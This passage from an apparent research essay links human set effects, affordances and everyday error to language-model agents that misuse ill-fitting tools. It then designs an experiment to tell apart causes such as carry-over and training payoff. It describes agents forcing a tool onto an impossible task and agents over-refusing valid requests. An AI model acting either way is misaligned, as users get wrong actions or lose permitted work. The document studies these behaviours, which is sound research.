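People in the water jar experiments acquired their habit a few minutes before the test, whereas chess players build theirs over years. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, gave expert players a position and asked for the quickest win. It contained a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. The players found the five-move solution and said they were looking for a faster one, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

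The shorter win was not too difficult for them. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked, a comparable group of experts found the three-move win. Sheridan and Reingold recount that, in a separate study the same year, the three researchers found that a familiar solution could make strong players perform like players three standard deviations weaker.

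Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) review this work in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* and conclude that the first idea keeps directing attention towards information that supports it, without the player's knowledge. The players were sincere when they said they were looking for something better, so a person's own report of having considered the alternatives is weak evidence that they did. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* (2022) describes a similar pattern in water-jar experiments, where people thinking aloud as they searched for a new method kept starting with the wrong jar.

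In these studies the familiar solution always worked, but Sheridan and Reingold tested what happens when it doesn't. They recruited 17 expert players and 17 unrated club players, and gave each player up to three minutes to choose White's best move in a series of positions. Four of the positions seemed to allow a familiar checkmate, but one of Black's pieces prevented it. In the first, the move that would normally start this checkmate was still good, though there was a better one. In the other three, it was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened White's position.

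Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 club players chose the familiar move when it was good, although the experts played better overall. The players who chose it kept looking at the same corner of the board until they answered, whereas the experts who found the best move gradually looked away. When the familiar move was a blunder, none of the experts and only a minority of the club players chose it, and both groups shifted their attention elsewhere.

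The players' explanations afterwards show that they made at least two different mistakes. Of the 16 who chose the good but inferior move, two experts and four club players still believed that it led to checkmate. They had recognized a pattern but missed the piece that spoiled it, which is quite similar to an agent's mistake with a near-miss tool. The other ten correctly thought that the move improved White's position, but they stopped looking before they found the better one.

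Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder gives the player feedback. A player who thinks the move through sees that it loses a piece, and so has a reason to look for another. A reasonably good move gives no such warning, and the player may think the problem is already solved. They see a similar difficulty in medicine, where a radiologist who has found one abnormality on a scan may miss a second. If they are right, a set is most dangerous when the familiar method appears to have worked.

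The experiment supports this explanation but does not settle it. Only one position had a good familiar move, and it always came before the three where the familiar move was a blunder. The order, or something else about that position, could account for part of the difference. The researchers also did not vary the feedback directly, for example by telling some players that their first choice was wrong.

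### Is it enough to see the alternative?

The eye-movement studies suggest that people fail because they don't notice the alternative. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* (2022), which used a different task, instead attributes the set effect to how participants understood the problem and how willing they were to explore. It suggests that schools may encourage the effect by teaching pupils to apply rules.

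An experiment by Shulman with rats also shows that knowing a better route is not always enough to make an animal take it. He let ten hungry rats learn a short path to food, then used a harness to make each one take a long, zigzag path about fifty times. When he removed the harness, the rats often kept taking the long path, although they had already learned the short one. Rats in a maze are very different from students doing sums, but Luchins had much the same worry about people, and warned of cases where "instead of the individual mastering the habit, the habit masters the individual".

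Both accounts may be right about different people or tasks, and they call for different remedies. A chess player who overlooks a three-move win needs to look at another part of the board, so pointing out the alternative would help. It would do less for a student who knows that a short route may exist but can't be bothered to look for it, because that student needs a reason to try.

### What helps people break a set

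Luchins first tried a warning. He had children write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the sixth problem, just before the first one with a short route. More than half of them used the simplest method on the remaining problems. Others paid the warning little attention, and some took it as a few more words to remember. The phrase didn't specify what to check. A more specific instruction, such as working out the sum before writing down the formula, might have helped more on the extinction problem, where one subtraction reveals the error.

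Luchins and Luchins wrote in a 1950 paper that their early attempts to prevent or weaken the set had mostly been ineffective. That year they replaced the numbers on paper with real jars and liquid, hoping people would look at the problem afresh. Shulman describes the results as "not very successful". The Luchinses thought that participants had brought their usual attitude to arithmetic to the task.

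*Einstellung defused* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn, 2011) later reported two experiments in which handling actual water jars weakened the effect. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier one, since the procedures and participants differed, but together they make it hard to say that physical contact with a problem reliably helps. Working on a computer may strengthen the effect. In the 1996 study, 21% and 17% of two groups who worked at computer terminals failed the extinction problem, compared with 6% of those who worked on paper with the same time limit. The paper group had only 18 members, so its 6% was one person. Some students said that typing answers encouraged them to work mechanically, and one said that the computer had practically hypnotized him.

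Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012), in *Mind the Trap*, trained people in mindfulness instead of changing the problem, and reported that the practice reduced rigidity on the water jar problems. They asked all participants to find the simplest and shortest solution, which removes some doubt about whether a participant was just saving effort.

The most promising remedies are probably less practice with a single method and more time to think, because Crooks and McNeil directly varied the amount of practice and Rokeach directly varied the time. Clear feedback may be just as important, but the chess evidence for it is indirect. Nearly all these remedies aim to help people find a better answer, but an agent without the right tool needs to recognize that it doesn't have one.

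### Problems with no solution

The problems in the water jar, candle and chess experiments all have a correct solution, so the researchers can call a participant rigid for missing it. These experiments therefore can't show whether a person would admit that a task was impossible. The stress experiments by Harris and Christie that Shulman describes did use unsolvable problems, but only to frustrate the participants before or during the real test. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone recognized that these problems had no solution.

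A series in which every problem has an answer may also teach people to expect one. In the formula above, declaring a problem impossible is another action, and each solved problem should reduce the solver's preference for it. This would make a participant more likely to force the old method onto a problem that had no solution. The people who called Luchins's extinction problem insoluble are evidence against a strong version of this idea, because they gave up on that problem even after five or six successes in a row.

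A small change to the jars would test whether people force the practised method onto an impossible problem or decline it. Suppose that, after the usual practice, jars A, B and C hold 28, 76 and 4 units and the goal is 25. All three capacities are multiples of 4, so filling and pouring can only produce multiples of 4, and 25 is impossible. The practised method, B − A − 2C, gives 76 − 28 − 8 = 40. A participant who still writes B − A − 2C has forced the method onto the problem, and one who writes that it can't be done has correctly declined. Mixing in ordinary extinction problems, which the practised method can't solve but a simpler one can, would identify participants who give up whenever the old method fails.

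## Why do people see uses that a tool does not have?

Duncker's participants overlooked a use that the box had. People also make the opposite mistake and try to use an object for something it can't do, such as tugging at a locked door because its handle looks made for pulling. Psychologists and designers describe both mistakes in terms of affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for a given user.

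### What an object offers and what it seems to offer

The American psychologist James Gibson coined the term "affordance" in 1966. In a 1979 book he defined the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes", whether this helps or harms the animal. An affordance depends on the user as well as the object. *Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) gives the example of a cat door, which a cat can pass through but Gaver cannot. An affordance doesn't depend on anyone noticing it, though. For example, people can fall into a pit even if brush covers it.

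Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the word "affordance" into design in 1988 with a narrower meaning, the actions that a user readily perceives as possible. In a room with an armchair and a softball, Gibson's definition includes throwing the chair, if the visitor is strong enough, and sitting on the ball. Norman's definition covers what the visitor is likely to do, which is to sit on the chair and throw the ball. Norman later said he hadn't meant to narrow the word, and in 2013 he proposed "signifiers" for the cues that show people where to act.

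Gaver kept Gibson's meaning but separated an affordance from the information about it. An action may or may not be possible, and the object may or may not look as if it allows the action. This gives four cases, shown below for a door and for the calendar agent's tools.

| Case | Possible? | Appears possible? | Door | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptible affordance | Yes | Yes | Pulling open an unlocked door by its handle | Adding a meeting with `create_event` |
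| Hidden affordance | Yes | No | Opening a door disguised as a bookcase | Moving a meeting with `create_event` and `delete_event` together |
| False affordance | No | Yes | Pulling open a locked door by its handle | Moving a meeting with `create_event` alone |
| Correct rejection | No | No | Pulling open a blank wall | Ordering lunch with `create_event` |

A near-miss tool such as `create_event` has a false affordance for one task, meaning it appears to have a use that it lacks, and a real affordance for another. The box in Duncker's candle problem has a hidden affordance, a real use that people fail to see.

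Gaver also distinguished the available information from how a person interprets it. If a tool that cannot move meetings has the description "Manage calendar events", the description is misleading and whoever wrote it is at fault. If the description reads "Adds a new event; cannot change existing events" and an agent still tries to use the tool to move a meeting, the description was accurate, and rewriting it may not help much.

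People often find out what an object can do by trying it. In Gaver's example of a door with a pivoting handle, a person sees that they can grasp the handle, feels it turn when they press down, and learns whether the door opens by pulling. He calls these sequential affordances, because acting on one reveals the next. Trying an object also exposes a false affordance quickly if the attempt fails. Someone who pulls on a locked door learns in about a second that it won't open, but an agent that uses `create_event` for a task it doesn't fit still gets a success message, so the attempt doesn't reveal the mistake.

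### Does seeing a tool prepare the hand?

A misleading appearance would be especially dangerous if just seeing an object started an action before the person had decided anything. *On the Temporal Dynamics of Tool Use* describes the best-known evidence for such an effect, an experiment by the psychologists Tucker and Ellis. Participants looked at pictures of objects with handles and pressed a key with their left or right hand to show whether each object was upright or upside down. They answered faster when the handle pointed towards the hand they had to use, even though its direction was irrelevant to the question.

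The effect is small. *A meta-analysis of the object-based compatibility effect* (2019) combined 88 results from 2,359 people and found an average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation (0.106). Warman, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Is there a lower visual field advantage for object affordances?*, put this at roughly 10 milliseconds. They found no effect when they tested 68 people who kept their eyes fixed on the object, with average response times of 623 milliseconds whichever way the handle pointed. They then tested another 68 people with the object above or below the point they were looking at. People responded 13 milliseconds faster with the matching hand when the object was below that point, but the handle made no reliable difference when the object was above it. Warman and colleagues suggest that the lower part of the visual field matters more because people mostly handle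 objects there. They also note that forbidding eye movements may have suppressed the effect in their first experiment.

Even where the effect appears, it may come from the handle's position rather than from anything to do with grasping. People generally respond faster with their left hand to something on the left, and a handle that sticks out to the left may simply draw attention to that side. Warman and colleagues describe a study with silhouettes of teapots in which people were faster with the hand on the side of the spout, which stuck out further than the handle, even though people don't pick up teapots by the spout. But they also describe an experiment in which an object stood either in front of a transparent screen or behind it. The handle affected response times only when the object was in front, where people could have reached it, and this is hard to explain by position alone.

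*Alignment effects in beer mugs* (Roest, Pecher and colleagues, 2016) tested the grasping explanation more directly. Participants responded to the colour of a beer mug by reaching out with one hand, either to grasp something or to press a button. If seeing the mug had prepared them to grasp it, its handle should have helped grasping more than pressing, but it helped both equally. The effect disappeared when participants only had to decide whether to respond, not which hand to use. Roest and colleagues conclude that the handle affects the competition between two possible responses and doesn't automatically activate either arm.

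*Stable and variable affordances are both automatic and flexible* (Borghi and Riggio, 2015) tries to reconcile the two sides by proposing that an object automatically evokes several actions at once, and that the person's goal then selects among them, probably by inhibiting the ones that don't fit. A knife, for example, evokes one grip for cutting and another for putting it away. This would explain why the results vary so much with the task, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any missing effect can be explained by saying the goal suppressed it.

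Studying a real movement avoids some of these problems with key presses. Rounis, van Polanen and Davare (2018), in *A direct effect of perception on action when grasping a cup*, asked 12 people to pick up a cup by its rim and move it. On other trials they had to grip the handle as if to drink. When they reached for the rim, they opened their fingers to 102.8 millimetres if the cup had no handle, 101.2 if the handle pointed away from the hand, and 100.0 if it pointed towards it. The rim was the same size each time. The handle seems to have shifted people's grip slightly towards the smaller one used for holding it, even though they didn't need the handle on those trials.

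But people used the wrong grip, or made a similar error, in fewer than 2% of trials. The handle changed their movement by a few millimetres and hardly ever changed their choice. Tucker and Ellis's group later said that the handle effect fits a readiness to grasp an object much better than a readiness to use it. These experiments measure only the readiness to grasp, which is very different from believing, for example, that a hammer will drive a screw.

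### Patients who use whatever is in front of them

Some people with frontal lobe damage use whatever is put before them. The French neurologist François Lhermitte named this "utilization behaviour" in *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983). He would put an everyday object, such as a glass, within a patient's reach and give no instructions. A healthy person would probably ask what to do with it, but these patients took it and used it. According to Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone (2014), in *Utilization Behavior*, a typical patient says that he wanted to do it. The patients didn't feel that the hand had moved by itself.

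Handing someone a glass can seem like asking them to drink, and Lhermitte noted that when he presented an object to his patients, they took it as an order to use it. Shallice and colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity in their 1989 paper, *The origins of utilization behaviour*. They gave a patient other tasks and didn't draw his attention to the objects nearby. He used them anyway, most often in the short gaps between tasks. He also used them more during tasks that involved listening and speaking than during tasks that occupied his eyes and hands.

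How often patients do this depends heavily on the test. Besnard, Allain and colleagues (2010), in *Utilization behavior*, added a method in which the patient describes an everyday activity while the examiner uncovers objects that may or may not be related to the activity. Iaccarino and colleagues report that in a later study of 60 patients with brain damage, this method produced utilization behaviour in 12 of the 30 with frontal damage. Lhermitte's method produced it in three of the 30, and Shallice's in none of the 60. Studies of frontotemporal dementia, which damages the same part of the brain, have found rates from zero to about 80%.

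One explanation is Norman and Shallice's model, in which familiar objects trigger learned routines that compete for control of the body. Usually the strongest routine wins, and a supervisory system intervenes when routine alone can't settle what to do. If damage weakens that system, seeing scissors can be enough to make the patient start cutting. Besnard and colleagues later proposed a social explanation, in which patients misread the examiner's intentions and think they are supposed to use the object. Shallice's patient is some evidence against this, since nobody had offered him anything.

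In *Executive and social-cognitive determinants of environmental dependency syndrome in behavioural frontotemporal dementia*, Flanagan, Lagarde and colleagues compared the two explanations in 32 patients with dementia. Utilization behaviour was not linked to poor scores on tests of mental control or on a test of understanding other people's intentions, but only five patients showed the behaviour, too few to rule out either explanation. Four of the five stopped when the examiner told them to. Thirteen patients copied the examiner's gestures without being asked, and both kinds of test helped predict this copying.

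Utilization behaviour is a weaker parallel to forced misuse than it first appears, because the patients use objects correctly. Iaccarino and colleagues write that such a patient can hang a picture, taking the measurements and fetching the hammer, which is the right tool for the task. The patient's error is doing something that nobody needed, which is closer to an agent's needless tool calls. Action disorganization syndrome, which the same review describes, is a nearer parallel. A patient with this condition who is making coffee may add a spoonful of butter instead of coffee powder. Butter can't replace the coffee, but the patient uses it at the same step of the task.

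### Overrating what a tool will save

People without brain damage also tend to favour tools. In two experiments published in 2014, twenty participants moved between 4 and 24 toilet rolls to a container 2 metres away. They could carry two at a time by hand or four at a time in a plastic tub, but they had to fetch the tub from 3.5 metres away in another direction and return it afterwards.

The distances are easy to work out. For n rolls, carrying by hand takes n/2 round trips of 4 metres, or 2n metres in all. With the tub it takes n/4 round trips, or n metres, plus 14 metres to fetch and return the tub. The tub therefore means less walking when

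n + 14 < 2n, that is, when n > 14.

When participants moved the rolls, using their hands was about 10 seconds faster than using the tub for 4 rolls and 6 seconds faster for 8. There was no difference at 12, and the tub was faster from 16 upwards. When they only imagined moving the rolls, pressing a key each time they pictured arriving somewhere, the tub already seemed faster at 12. The error came from the walk to the tub and back, which they imagined much too quickly. They judged the carrying about as well with the tub as without it.

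In the second experiment, another 20 people looked at photographs of the rolls and chose a method, expecting to carry out some of their choices. They clearly preferred the tub for 12 rolls or more and their hands for 4. For 8 rolls, where the hands were faster, ten people consistently chose the tub and seven chose their hands. Some of them may have cared more about effort or convenience than about saving six seconds, so choosing the tub was not necessarily a mistake. The participants had also practised only four times.

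Décombe, Brunel and colleagues later extended this work to 24 patients with schizophrenia and 24 other people in *Getting a tool gives wings even in schizophrenia*. They report that the patients too underestimated the effort of using a tool. In all these experiments, the tool could do the job and people misjudged only whether it was worth fetching. That misjudgment could make someone use a tool too readily, but it doesn't explain why they would choose one that can't work.

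### Slips and best guesses

Two theories of everyday error come closer to explaining that choice. Norman's *Errors in Human Performance* classifies errors, especially those of highly skilled people working in demanding systems. Norman calls an action a "slip" when it differs from what the person meant to do. A description slip happens when the person's intention doesn't specify the object precisely enough, so a similar object nearby also fits. For example, someone who means to put the lid on the sugar bowl might put it on a coffee cup with the same size of opening, because "put the lid on the round thing" describes both. Such slips are more likely when the objects look alike and are close together, and the person is thinking about something else.

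The British psychologist James Reason gave a more general account in his 1990 book *Human Error*. He argued that when a situation doesn't fully determine what to do, people fall back on two rules of thumb. They look for a stored response that matches the cues in front of them, which he called similarity matching. If several match about equally well, they choose the one they have used most often, which he called frequency gambling. A pharmacist who reads a smudged drug name may take it for the drug she dispenses every day, and the habit persists because this guess is usually right.

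Freed and Remington, in *A conceptual framework for predicting error in complex human-machine environments*, built a related idea into a computer model at NASA's Ames Research Center. The model doesn't always make the effort to retrieve a relevant fact from memory. Without that fact, it acts on a default assumption and makes an error if the assumption is false. For example, a driver who has promised to stop at the shop might not recall the promise and go straight home. The model is meant to show interface designers where such errors are likely.

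The two theories predict different effects of experience. If description slips are the cause, people should be at risk of using even a rarely used object by mistake whenever it looks enough like the right one. Frequency gambling predicts that when two objects match the cues equally well, people will pick the one they have used more. An experimenter could test this by making two tools look the same and varying how often people had practised with each. The water jar experiments varied practice with a method, but not how closely the method resembled the correct one.

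Reason's account fits a missing tool better. In the usual description slip, such as putting the sugar bowl's lid on the cup next to it, the right object is there and a more careful look would find it. If the right tool is absent, looking more carefully won't find it, but a search for the closest match still produces an answer. Similarity matching doesn't require the best match to be good enough, so a person needs a separate check, such as asking what would be different once the tool had run.

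People also tend to discover slips more easily than wrong beliefs. The person with the lid knows what she intended and can see that the sugar bowl is still open, but someone who believes the cup is the sugar bowl sees what he expected.

### Designing the mistake out

A designer can remove a false affordance by making the action possible, such as by giving the calendar an update function, or by stopping it from looking possible. Designers usually do the second by making limits visible. Gaver's examples include a flat plate on a door, which allows only pushing, and the scroll bar on a Macintosh, where a narrow grey shaft shows that the box inside moves up and down but not sideways. He says that if an object's appearance suggests the wrong action, errors are common and the designer has to add signs. Signs are a weaker remedy because people must read them and remember them when they reach for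 the handle.

Making a tool's limits visible can also hide some of its uses. Gaver describes a system in which users could move and edit the on-screen buttons as well as press them. The buttons looked like solid, raised objects, so people pressed them without instruction but didn't think of changing them. That appearance made moving and editing hidden affordances.

Distinct shapes reduce confusion between similar objects. In many aircraft, the landing gear lever ends in a small wheel and the wing flap lever in a flap-shaped knob, so a pilot can tell them apart by touch. This helps prevent description slips, because even a vague intention fits only one lever. Distinct shapes help less when the right object is missing, although a tool that looks different from the missing one should be less tempting.

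For errors with serious consequences, Norman recommends a stronger remedy called a forcing function, which prevents a person from continuing until some condition is met. A microwave oven won't run with its door open, and many cars won't shift out of park unless the driver is pressing the brake. A calendar could likewise require the user to confirm before it adds a second budget meeting on the same day. Unlike a sign, a forcing function works even when the person isn't paying attention.

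However, the designer has to know in advance which condition to check, and a forcing function that stops legitimate actions soon becomes a nuisance. Someone who holds two budget meetings every Thursday will learn to click "confirm" without reading the message.

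## What hypotheses about agents follow, and how could they be told apart?

The research on people suggests several reasons why an agent might call `create_event` to move a meeting, and work on language models adds others. The six hypotheses below differ in what makes the call attractive or declining unattractive, so an experimenter should be able to find out which matter by changing one feature of the situation at a time.

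### Six possible causes

The closest parallel to the water jars is carry-over, in which an agent that has just succeeded with a tool keeps using it when the next task needs something else. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, changed which of several equivalent tools worked without telling the models, and some kept calling tools that had stopped working. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, found that agents repeated an earlier calendar call after the service had renamed one of its fields. The tasks in both studies were still possible, so neither shows that agents use an unsuitable tool when a task is impossible. Only carry-over predicts that, given the same request and tools, an agent will misuse a tool more often if it succeeded with that tool earlier in the session.

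Habits could also come from training. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model extra training on text full of one tool's description. The share of the time it chose that tool over four others that did the same job rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below an even share of 20%. Under the familiarity hypothesis, a model would prefer a tool it was trained on even when that tool doesn't fit the task. If so, two copies of a model, each trained on a different tool, would misuse different tools in a new session even though they see the same descriptions.

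A third hypothesis is that agents may misuse a tool because it resembles the request, as `create_event` shares a key word with a request to move an event. Blankenstein and colleagues found that closeness in meaning between request and description was the best predictor of which tool a model chose, although all the features they measured together explained less than 40% of the variation. If resemblance also causes misuse, rewording a tool's description should change how often agents misuse it, even in a new session and when the tool's code stays the same.

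An agent might also call a tool just because it is on the list, as Lhermitte's patients used a glass because it was within reach. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, models called tools unrelated to the request, which fits this idea. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that several models used a calculator on nearly every arithmetic problem, including some where they didn't need it and it did more harm than good. In its pure form, the presence hypothesis predicts that an agent asked to move a meeting would call a currency converter about as often as `create_event`.

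Some findings fit two hypotheses. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), giving a coding agent a dedicated editing tool made it less likely to follow up on files it had discovered. The tool's presence could explain this, but so could familiarity. The researchers suspect a habit from earlier training, because the agent had never used the tool in its final round of training.

The fifth hypothesis, no exit, is that agents misuse tools partly because their tool lists offer many ways to act and usually no way to decline, although an agent can always decline in its reply. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks that they could not finish without outside help. Adding a tool for handing the task to a human cut the share of runs that used up their whole budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The hypothesis predicts that such a tool will reduce forced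 misuse even if nothing else changes. In this study, however, the tool came with instructions on when to use it and, by the researchers' account, signalled to the model that an unfinished task was acceptable. Permission to stop may have helped more than the tool itself.

Finally, an agent may recognize that a tool doesn't fit and call it anyway because training rewarded trying more than declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 5% chance of guessing right averages 0.05 points by guessing and zero by leaving a blank, so guessing is always worthwhile. A model trained on such scores may also learn to guess. The payoff hypothesis applies this reasoning to tool calls. It predicts that an agent will misuse a tool even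 if, when asked, it correctly says that the tool can't do the task.

Several of these causes may operate at once. Carry-over, familiarity and resemblance could all make an agent overestimate p, the probability that the tool will work, while training that does not penalize wrong calls could lower the threshold, the value of p above which the agent makes the call. Suppose the threshold should be 0.6 but training has lowered it to 0.3, and resemblance has raised the agent's estimate of p from almost zero to 0.4. The agent makes the call, but it would have declined with only one of these errors.

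### Do people prefer acting to doing nothing?

Calling a tool just to do something may look like a human weakness, for which the best-known evidence comes from football. *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) analysed 286 penalty kicks from top leagues and championships. The ball reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so a goalkeeper has to choose a direction at about the same time as the kicker.

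| Goalkeeper's choice | Times chosen | Penalties saved |
|---|---|---|
| Jump left | 141 (49.3%) | 14.2% |
| Stay in the centre | 18 (6.3%) | 33.3% |
| Jump right | 127 (44.4%) | 12.6% |

Staying in the centre appeared to work more than twice as well as jumping, but goalkeepers rarely did it. Bar-Eli and colleagues explain this with norm theory, which holds that a bad outcome feels worse when it follows unusual behaviour. Goalkeepers normally jump, so conceding a goal feels worse after standing still, which seems like not trying, than after jumping the wrong way.

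They also surveyed 32 leading goalkeepers in Israel, and 25 considered jumping more normal than staying in the centre. The evidence on regret was weaker. Seventeen goalkeepers said they would feel equally bad about a goal whether they had jumped or stayed, and 15 of them gave the highest possible rating in both cases. Of the other 15 goalkeepers, 11 said they would feel worse after staying and four said they would feel worse after jumping (p = 0.07).

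Goalkeepers who stayed in the centre saved six of 18 kicks, so their true saving rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 56%. They may also have stayed when something about the kicker's approach suggested a central shot. Of the kicks they stayed for, 56% (10 of 18) went to the centre, compared with 27% of the kicks they jumped for. A fairer comparison applies the saving rate for each combination of kick and jump to all 286 kicks. By that calculation, a goalkeeper who always stayed in the centre would save about 17%, compared with 12% for always jumping left and 11% for always jumping right. This reduces the advantage of staying from about 20 percentage points to about 5.

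*Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) reanalysed these data along with 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga and rejected the idea of a bias. Its main objection is that Bar-Eli and colleagues treated a penalty as one person's decision, when it is a contest between two people. If goalkeepers stayed in the centre more often, kickers would aim for the corners and the advantage of staying would disappear. In an analysis that allowed for this, goalkeepers' choices were close to optimal. Bar-Eli and colleagues had already acknowledged this objection and limited their claim to how kickers behaved at the time.

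Even if the goalkeepers were biased, people in general don't seem to prefer acting. Bar-Eli and colleagues note that nearly all earlier research found a preference for inaction. In one experiment, participants compared two investors who had each missed out on $1,200, one by switching shares and the other by not switching. Most thought the one who had switched would feel more regret. The goalkeeper study is therefore poor evidence that human writing has given language models a general urge to act. Norm theory suggests looking instead at what an agent's training has made normal. The dispute also shows that researchers can't call an action biased until they have worked out what each option was worth.

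### An experiment modelled on the water jars

Luchins gave people practice with one formula and then a problem it didn't solve. An experimenter could do the same with agents and one tool, `create_event`. Half the agents would first complete five requests the tool can handle, such as adding a lunch on Friday. The other half would get no practice with it. Each agent would then get one of three test tasks.

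| Test task | Request | Calendar tools on the list | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| T fits | Add a budget meeting on Thursday at 4 pm | `search_events`, `create_event` | Call `create_event` |
| Another tool fits | Move Thursday's budget meeting to 4 pm | `search_events`, `create_event`, `update_event` | Call `update_event` |
| No tool fits | Move Thursday's budget meeting to 4 pm | `search_events`, `create_event` | Decline, or offer to do part of the job |

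The request to move the meeting is the same whether or not `update_event` is on the list, so any difference in behaviour must come from the missing tool. When `update_event` is available, the task resembles Luchins's extinction problem, where the old method failed but another worked. Removing the tool makes the task more like a jar puzzle with no solution.

The experimenter also varies three other features. T has either its usual name and description or a drier version, such as `append_row`, that resembles the request less. Both descriptions must give the same facts about what the tool does, or the experiment would test missing information instead of resemblance. The list may include a `cannot_complete` tool, and the prompt may state how harmful errors are, for example that a wrong calendar entry does much more damage than an honest refusal. This makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations,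 or 9,600 sessions at 200 each. That many sessions would be impractical with students, but software makes them feasible, and Xu and colleagues ran more than 12,000.

The agents without practice should first complete five tasks with unrelated tools, such as looking up the weather, so that both groups have had similar conversations and the same number of successes. A small study of one model suggests that an empty history is a poor control. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave the model a simulated door to open and an optional check that could not provide new information. The model made the check first in 14 of 48 sessions with no earlier conversation, but in none of the 48 that began with a remark that penguins are birds. A third group that only chats would show whether a run of successes with any tool makes agents less willing to decline.

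Agents should do the practice tasks themselves rather than receive a written history of them. When Xu and colleagues supplied a history that included a step for checking the result, agents copied the check and most of the harm from outdated experience disappeared. The experimenter should also randomize the order of the tools, because Blankenstein and colleagues found that models often favoured tools near the top of the list.

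### What the results would mean

Take an invented result for the task that no tool fits. Agents without practice force `create_event` onto it in 30% of 200 sessions, and agents with practice do so in 45% of 200. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.048.

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the true difference is probably between 6 and 24 points. That would be good evidence for carry-over, but carry-over couldn't be the only cause, because agents that had never used T in the session still misused it 30% of the time.

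The interval assumes the sessions are independent. If the experimenter used only 20 different requests and ran each one ten times per group, a few oddly worded requests could distort the result, and the analysis would have to allow for that. Testing whether practice does more harm when T resembles the request takes more data, because it compares two differences. With similar rates and 200 sessions per combination, the interval for that comparison is about 13 points either way. Narrowing it back to 9 points would take 400 sessions per combination.

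| Hypothesis | Result that would favour it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-over | Practice with T raises misuse of T more than practice with other tools does | Both groups misuse T equally often |
| Familiarity | Copies of a model trained on different tools misuse different tools | The copies misuse the same tools |
| Resemblance | Misuse falls when `create_event` becomes `append_row` | The new name and description make no difference |
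| Presence | Agents call an unrelated tool as often as `create_event` | Agents ignore the unrelated tool |
| No exit | `cannot_complete` reduces misuse when the prompt says nothing about costs | It makes no difference without stated costs |
| Payoff | Agents that recognize the misfit call T anyway, but less often when errors have a stated cost | Agents that misuse T believe it fits |

To test the familiarity and presence hypotheses, the researchers would need to add to the 48 combinations: specially trained copies of a model for familiarity, and a list whose only tools are unrelated to the request for presence. With so many comparisons, some differences will look convincing by chance, so the researchers should write down their predictions first.

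The task that `update_event` fits helps to separate carry-over from resemblance. If practice makes agents call `create_event` even when `update_event` is available, carry-over is the more likely cause, because `update_event` matches the request better. If they misuse `create_event` only when `update_event` is missing, resemblance remains possible, because `create_event` is then the closest match. The no-exit and payoff hypotheses would also remain possible.

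The task that T fits is included to detect over-refusal. Without it, an agent that declined everything would look perfect, because declining is correct on the task that no tool fits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that stating the consequences of errors raises correct declining from 55% to 80%. If agents still decline only 5% of the tasks that T fits, d′, which measures how well they distinguish the two kinds of task, rises from about 1.8 to 2.5. If they went from declining 5% of those tasks to declining 18%, d′ stays at about 1.8, and the agents have only become more cautious. That would still be some evidence for the payoff hypothesis, which predicts that agents respond to the consequences of errors, but agents would also refuse more reasonable requests.

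To test the payoff hypothesis properly, researchers also need to know whether the agent recognized that the tool didn't fit the task. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) copied sessions partway through and asked each copy a question with a one-word answer, so that asking couldn't affect the original agent. Here, the question would be whether `create_event` can change an existing event. If the copy says yes, the agent has probably misjudged the tool. If the copy says no and the original makes the call anyway, that favours the payoff hypothesis, but the question may have drawn the copy's attention to a limit that the original never considered. Researchers could avoid asking by examining the model's internal state. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* found that this state predicted whether a tool was needed better than the model's stated reasoning did.

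If stating the consequences of a wrong call in the prompt reduces misuse among agents whose copies recognized the misfit, those agents were probably responding to the consequences. If stating them makes no difference, the payoff hypothesis could still be true, because training may have left a habit that one sentence in a prompt can't change. Training copies of the same model with different penalties for wrong calls would test the payoff hypothesis directly.

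## Do agents carry a tool over from tasks where it worked?

The first hypothesis, carry-over, concerns habits an agent picks up from its context, which is the text of the current session, including its own earlier calls and their results. Luchins's students are closer to this case. The second hypothesis, familiarity, concerns habits from training, which ended before the session began, and the chess experts are closer to that case.

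### When the working tool changes without warning

The most direct evidence about context comes from Ye's set-shifting test. It adapts the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which people work out a sorting rule from feedback and the rule then changes without warning. Ye had agents schedule meetings instead of sorting cards. Each agent had three groups of five tools for finding a free slot, with names such as `calendar_lookup`, `meeting_slot_generator` and `slot_window_lookup`. All 15 tools took the same inputs and did the same job, but only one group worked at a time, and tools in the other two returned only a failure notice.

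A full session had 90 turns, and the user made a new request on each one. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye continued copies of the same session in three ways: group A worked again, group C worked for the first time, or, as a control, group B kept working. The two copies with a change split again in the same way after turn 65. Ye ran 16 of these branching sessions for each of four models.

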